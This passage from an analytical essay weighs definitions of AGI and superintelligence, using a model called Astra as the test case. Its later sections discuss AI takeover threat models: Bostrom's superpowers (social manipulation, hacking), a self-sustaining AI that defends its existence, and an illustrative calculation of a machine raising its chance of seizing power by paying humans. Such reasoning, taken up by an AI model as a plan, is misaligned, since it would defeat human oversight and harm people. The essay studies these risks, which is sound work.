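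The evidence on efficiency is better, though it depends on what we count. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize calculates that the energy a person's brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, although that price covers many games and much more than electricity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a judge who counted energy instead of actions might well prefer the human.

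GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals, would be the obvious evidence on whether Astra meets the charter's definition, but EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra. OpenAI did report scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures can't show whether Astra outperforms people. But a system that fails more than half of the workflows doesn't obviously count as "highly autonomous".

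Astra also has no published score on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5. To qualify as AGI under that definition, Astra would need full marks for storing memories, where GPT-5 got none. The harness behind Astra's 99.9% preserves its reasoning between moves, but remembering a person's name the next day is a different task. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against mistaking such workarounds for real breadth. They describe using a very long working memory in place of long-term storage as a "capability contortion".

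| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas | Unknown | A score in each area |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Comparisons with people over most paid work, including physical work |
| $100 billion in profit | Not shown | The profit that Astra can generate |
| Forecasting Research Institute's occupations | Not shown, and unlikely | Comparisons with top professionals in every listed occupation |
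| ARC Prize | Not shown | Tests of open-ended tasks and many more human skills |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not shown, and very unlikely | Comparisons with the best humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks |
| "Super Intelligence" as a replacement for "AI" | Yes | None |

The only clear "yes" is for superintelligence, which is supposed to describe a more powerful machine than AGI. Better evidence could settle most of the others without any agreement about what intelligence is. Huang and Marcus could both accept that Astra meets one definition and fails another, but still disagree about which definition deserves the name AGI.

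### Choosing tasks by what would give a machine power

Todd says definitions help us identify important concepts. On this view, we should choose tasks based on what we want to know about a machine. To find out whether it could take control from humans, for example, we don't need to test it on every task.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a list that suits this purpose. He describes six *cognitive superpowers*, each of which a system has if it greatly excels at the corresponding task:

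- *Intelligence amplification* is improving its own intelligence.
- *Strategizing* is planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents.
- *Social manipulation* is persuading and influencing people.
- *Hacking* is finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems.
- *Technology research* is inventing and developing new technologies.
- *Economic productivity* is doing intellectual work that earns money.

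A machine could have all six and still write terrible poetry and fail to recognise a tune. It might then fall short of Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, if music and poetry count as enough of the domains that interest us. But these failures would do little to protect anybody it was trying to overpower. An argument about that danger therefore doesn't depend on the machine excelling in "virtually all domains", and it avoids the problem of how to count them.

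Pluralists reply that even six tasks are too many to group under one name. Oldenburg and colleagues say realists see superintelligence as the main risk and look for one general way to align it with human interests, while pluralists see different threats in different domains, each needing its own solution. A bank worried about hacking and a health agency worried about new diseases might have little use for a shared measure of machine intelligence.

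Hendrycks and colleagues do something similar when they define several dangerous kinds of AI separately from AGI. A *Pandemic AI* could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. A *Cyberwarfare AI* could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and a *Self-Sustaining AI* could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. Any of these could arrive before or after AGI. The White House accord also takes this approach despite its name, since its controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

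Astra is a good example for the pluralists. OpenAI says it is the first model to cross the Critical threshold in the company's safety framework, which means it can find unknown vulnerabilities and attack well-defended systems largely by itself. During testing, it found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine in Google's browser. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of approved users. It could decide to do this without knowing whether Astra was AGI, and knowing would not have helped much.

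But threats in different domains can combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan to seize power requires hacking a system, persuading someone and running a laboratory. A machine has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the first two steps but only a 5% chance at the third, because it can't do the physical work. If the chances are independent, the whole plan has a 4% chance of success. Now suppose that the hack also brings in money, and that the machine can pay people to run the laboratory, which raises its chance at the third step to 60%. The whole plan then has about a 49% chance of success.

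Testing laboratory skills alone would have missed this. Bostrom argues more generally that a machine with the power of intelligence amplification could use it to gain the other powers. How easily it could do so is an empirical question, and a pluralist may doubt that it would be easy. But anyone who wants to rule out such plans has to examine the machine's abilities together, even without combining them into a single score.

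### How far ahead a dangerous machine must be

People who worry about AI takeover also disagree about what "superintelligence" should mean. Some think it has always meant an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly everything, and they object to applying it to systems that excel at some programming tasks but lose track of longer ones. They point out that a calculator might count as superintelligent under such a loose definition.

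Others think it is too late to defend the old meaning. They suggest "overwhelming superintelligence" for a machine so far beyond humanity as a whole that people couldn't resist it unless they too had become vastly more capable. An ordinary superintelligence might be smarter than any one person without being able to defeat everybody. They think people could perhaps build the ordinary kind and survive, though many copies working together might still be dangerous.

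One objection to the new term is that a machine's intelligence alone doesn't determine whether it overwhelms us. A machine only slightly ahead of us might win by surprise, or because people used only a fraction of their strength against it, while a more intelligent one might lose to people who had prepared well. People who raise this objection prefer the term "takeover-capable AI", which describes the danger directly. Some of them also distinguish a machine that nobody can control from one that could build such a machine if it had enough computers, because people can still stop the second by denying it the computers.

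The objection seems correct, because how intelligent a machine must be to survive without human help depends on the technology available to it. On today's internet, it could earn money and order the parts it needed, but with only the technology of 1800, it might have to begin by mining coal.

### Whether a purpose answers the adaptation theorist

Defining superintelligence as "takeover-capable" requires a list of tasks and a context, which includes how well people have prepared. A system might be able to take control in one world but not another, much as Otto can find the museum in Manhattan but not in the woods. So anyone who adopts this definition has accepted the mild reading of the adaptation theorist's argument, that a claim of superintelligence is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and context.

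But a purpose also gives us a reason to weight some tasks more than others, and the third step of the argument denies that we have such a reason. If we want to know whether a machine could take control, an ability matters to the extent that it raises the machine's chance of doing so. We could be wrong about how much it does. For instance, hacking would matter less if the important computers all turned out to be disconnected from any network. Nobody could discover in the same way how much chess should count towards intelligence in general.

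The same idea lets us compare different abilities by how much each would help a particular plan, even though there may be no general exchange rate between them. If better persuasion would raise a plan's chance of success by 10 percentage points and better hacking would raise it by 5, the improvement in persuasion would help that plan more. The combined gain won't always equal their sum, as the laboratory example shows, but we can compare the separate gains without assuming that both skills contain some shared substance called intelligence.

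The adaptation theorist can reply that we are now measuring danger instead of intelligence, and that pluralists had already proposed ranking agents by how dangerous they are. This is partly true, since a simple program connected to a missile could be very dangerous without being intelligent. Bostrom's list avoids this problem by including only cognitive abilities, but someone still had to decide which abilities to include.

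People also assess machines for purposes other than preventing a takeover. A hospital wants to know which system can diagnose its patients, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to know how closely a machine matches an educated human mind. The machine with all six superpowers might fail both tests if it knew no medicine and couldn't process sound. The hospital could then reasonably refuse to buy a machine that a government could reasonably treat as a superintelligence.
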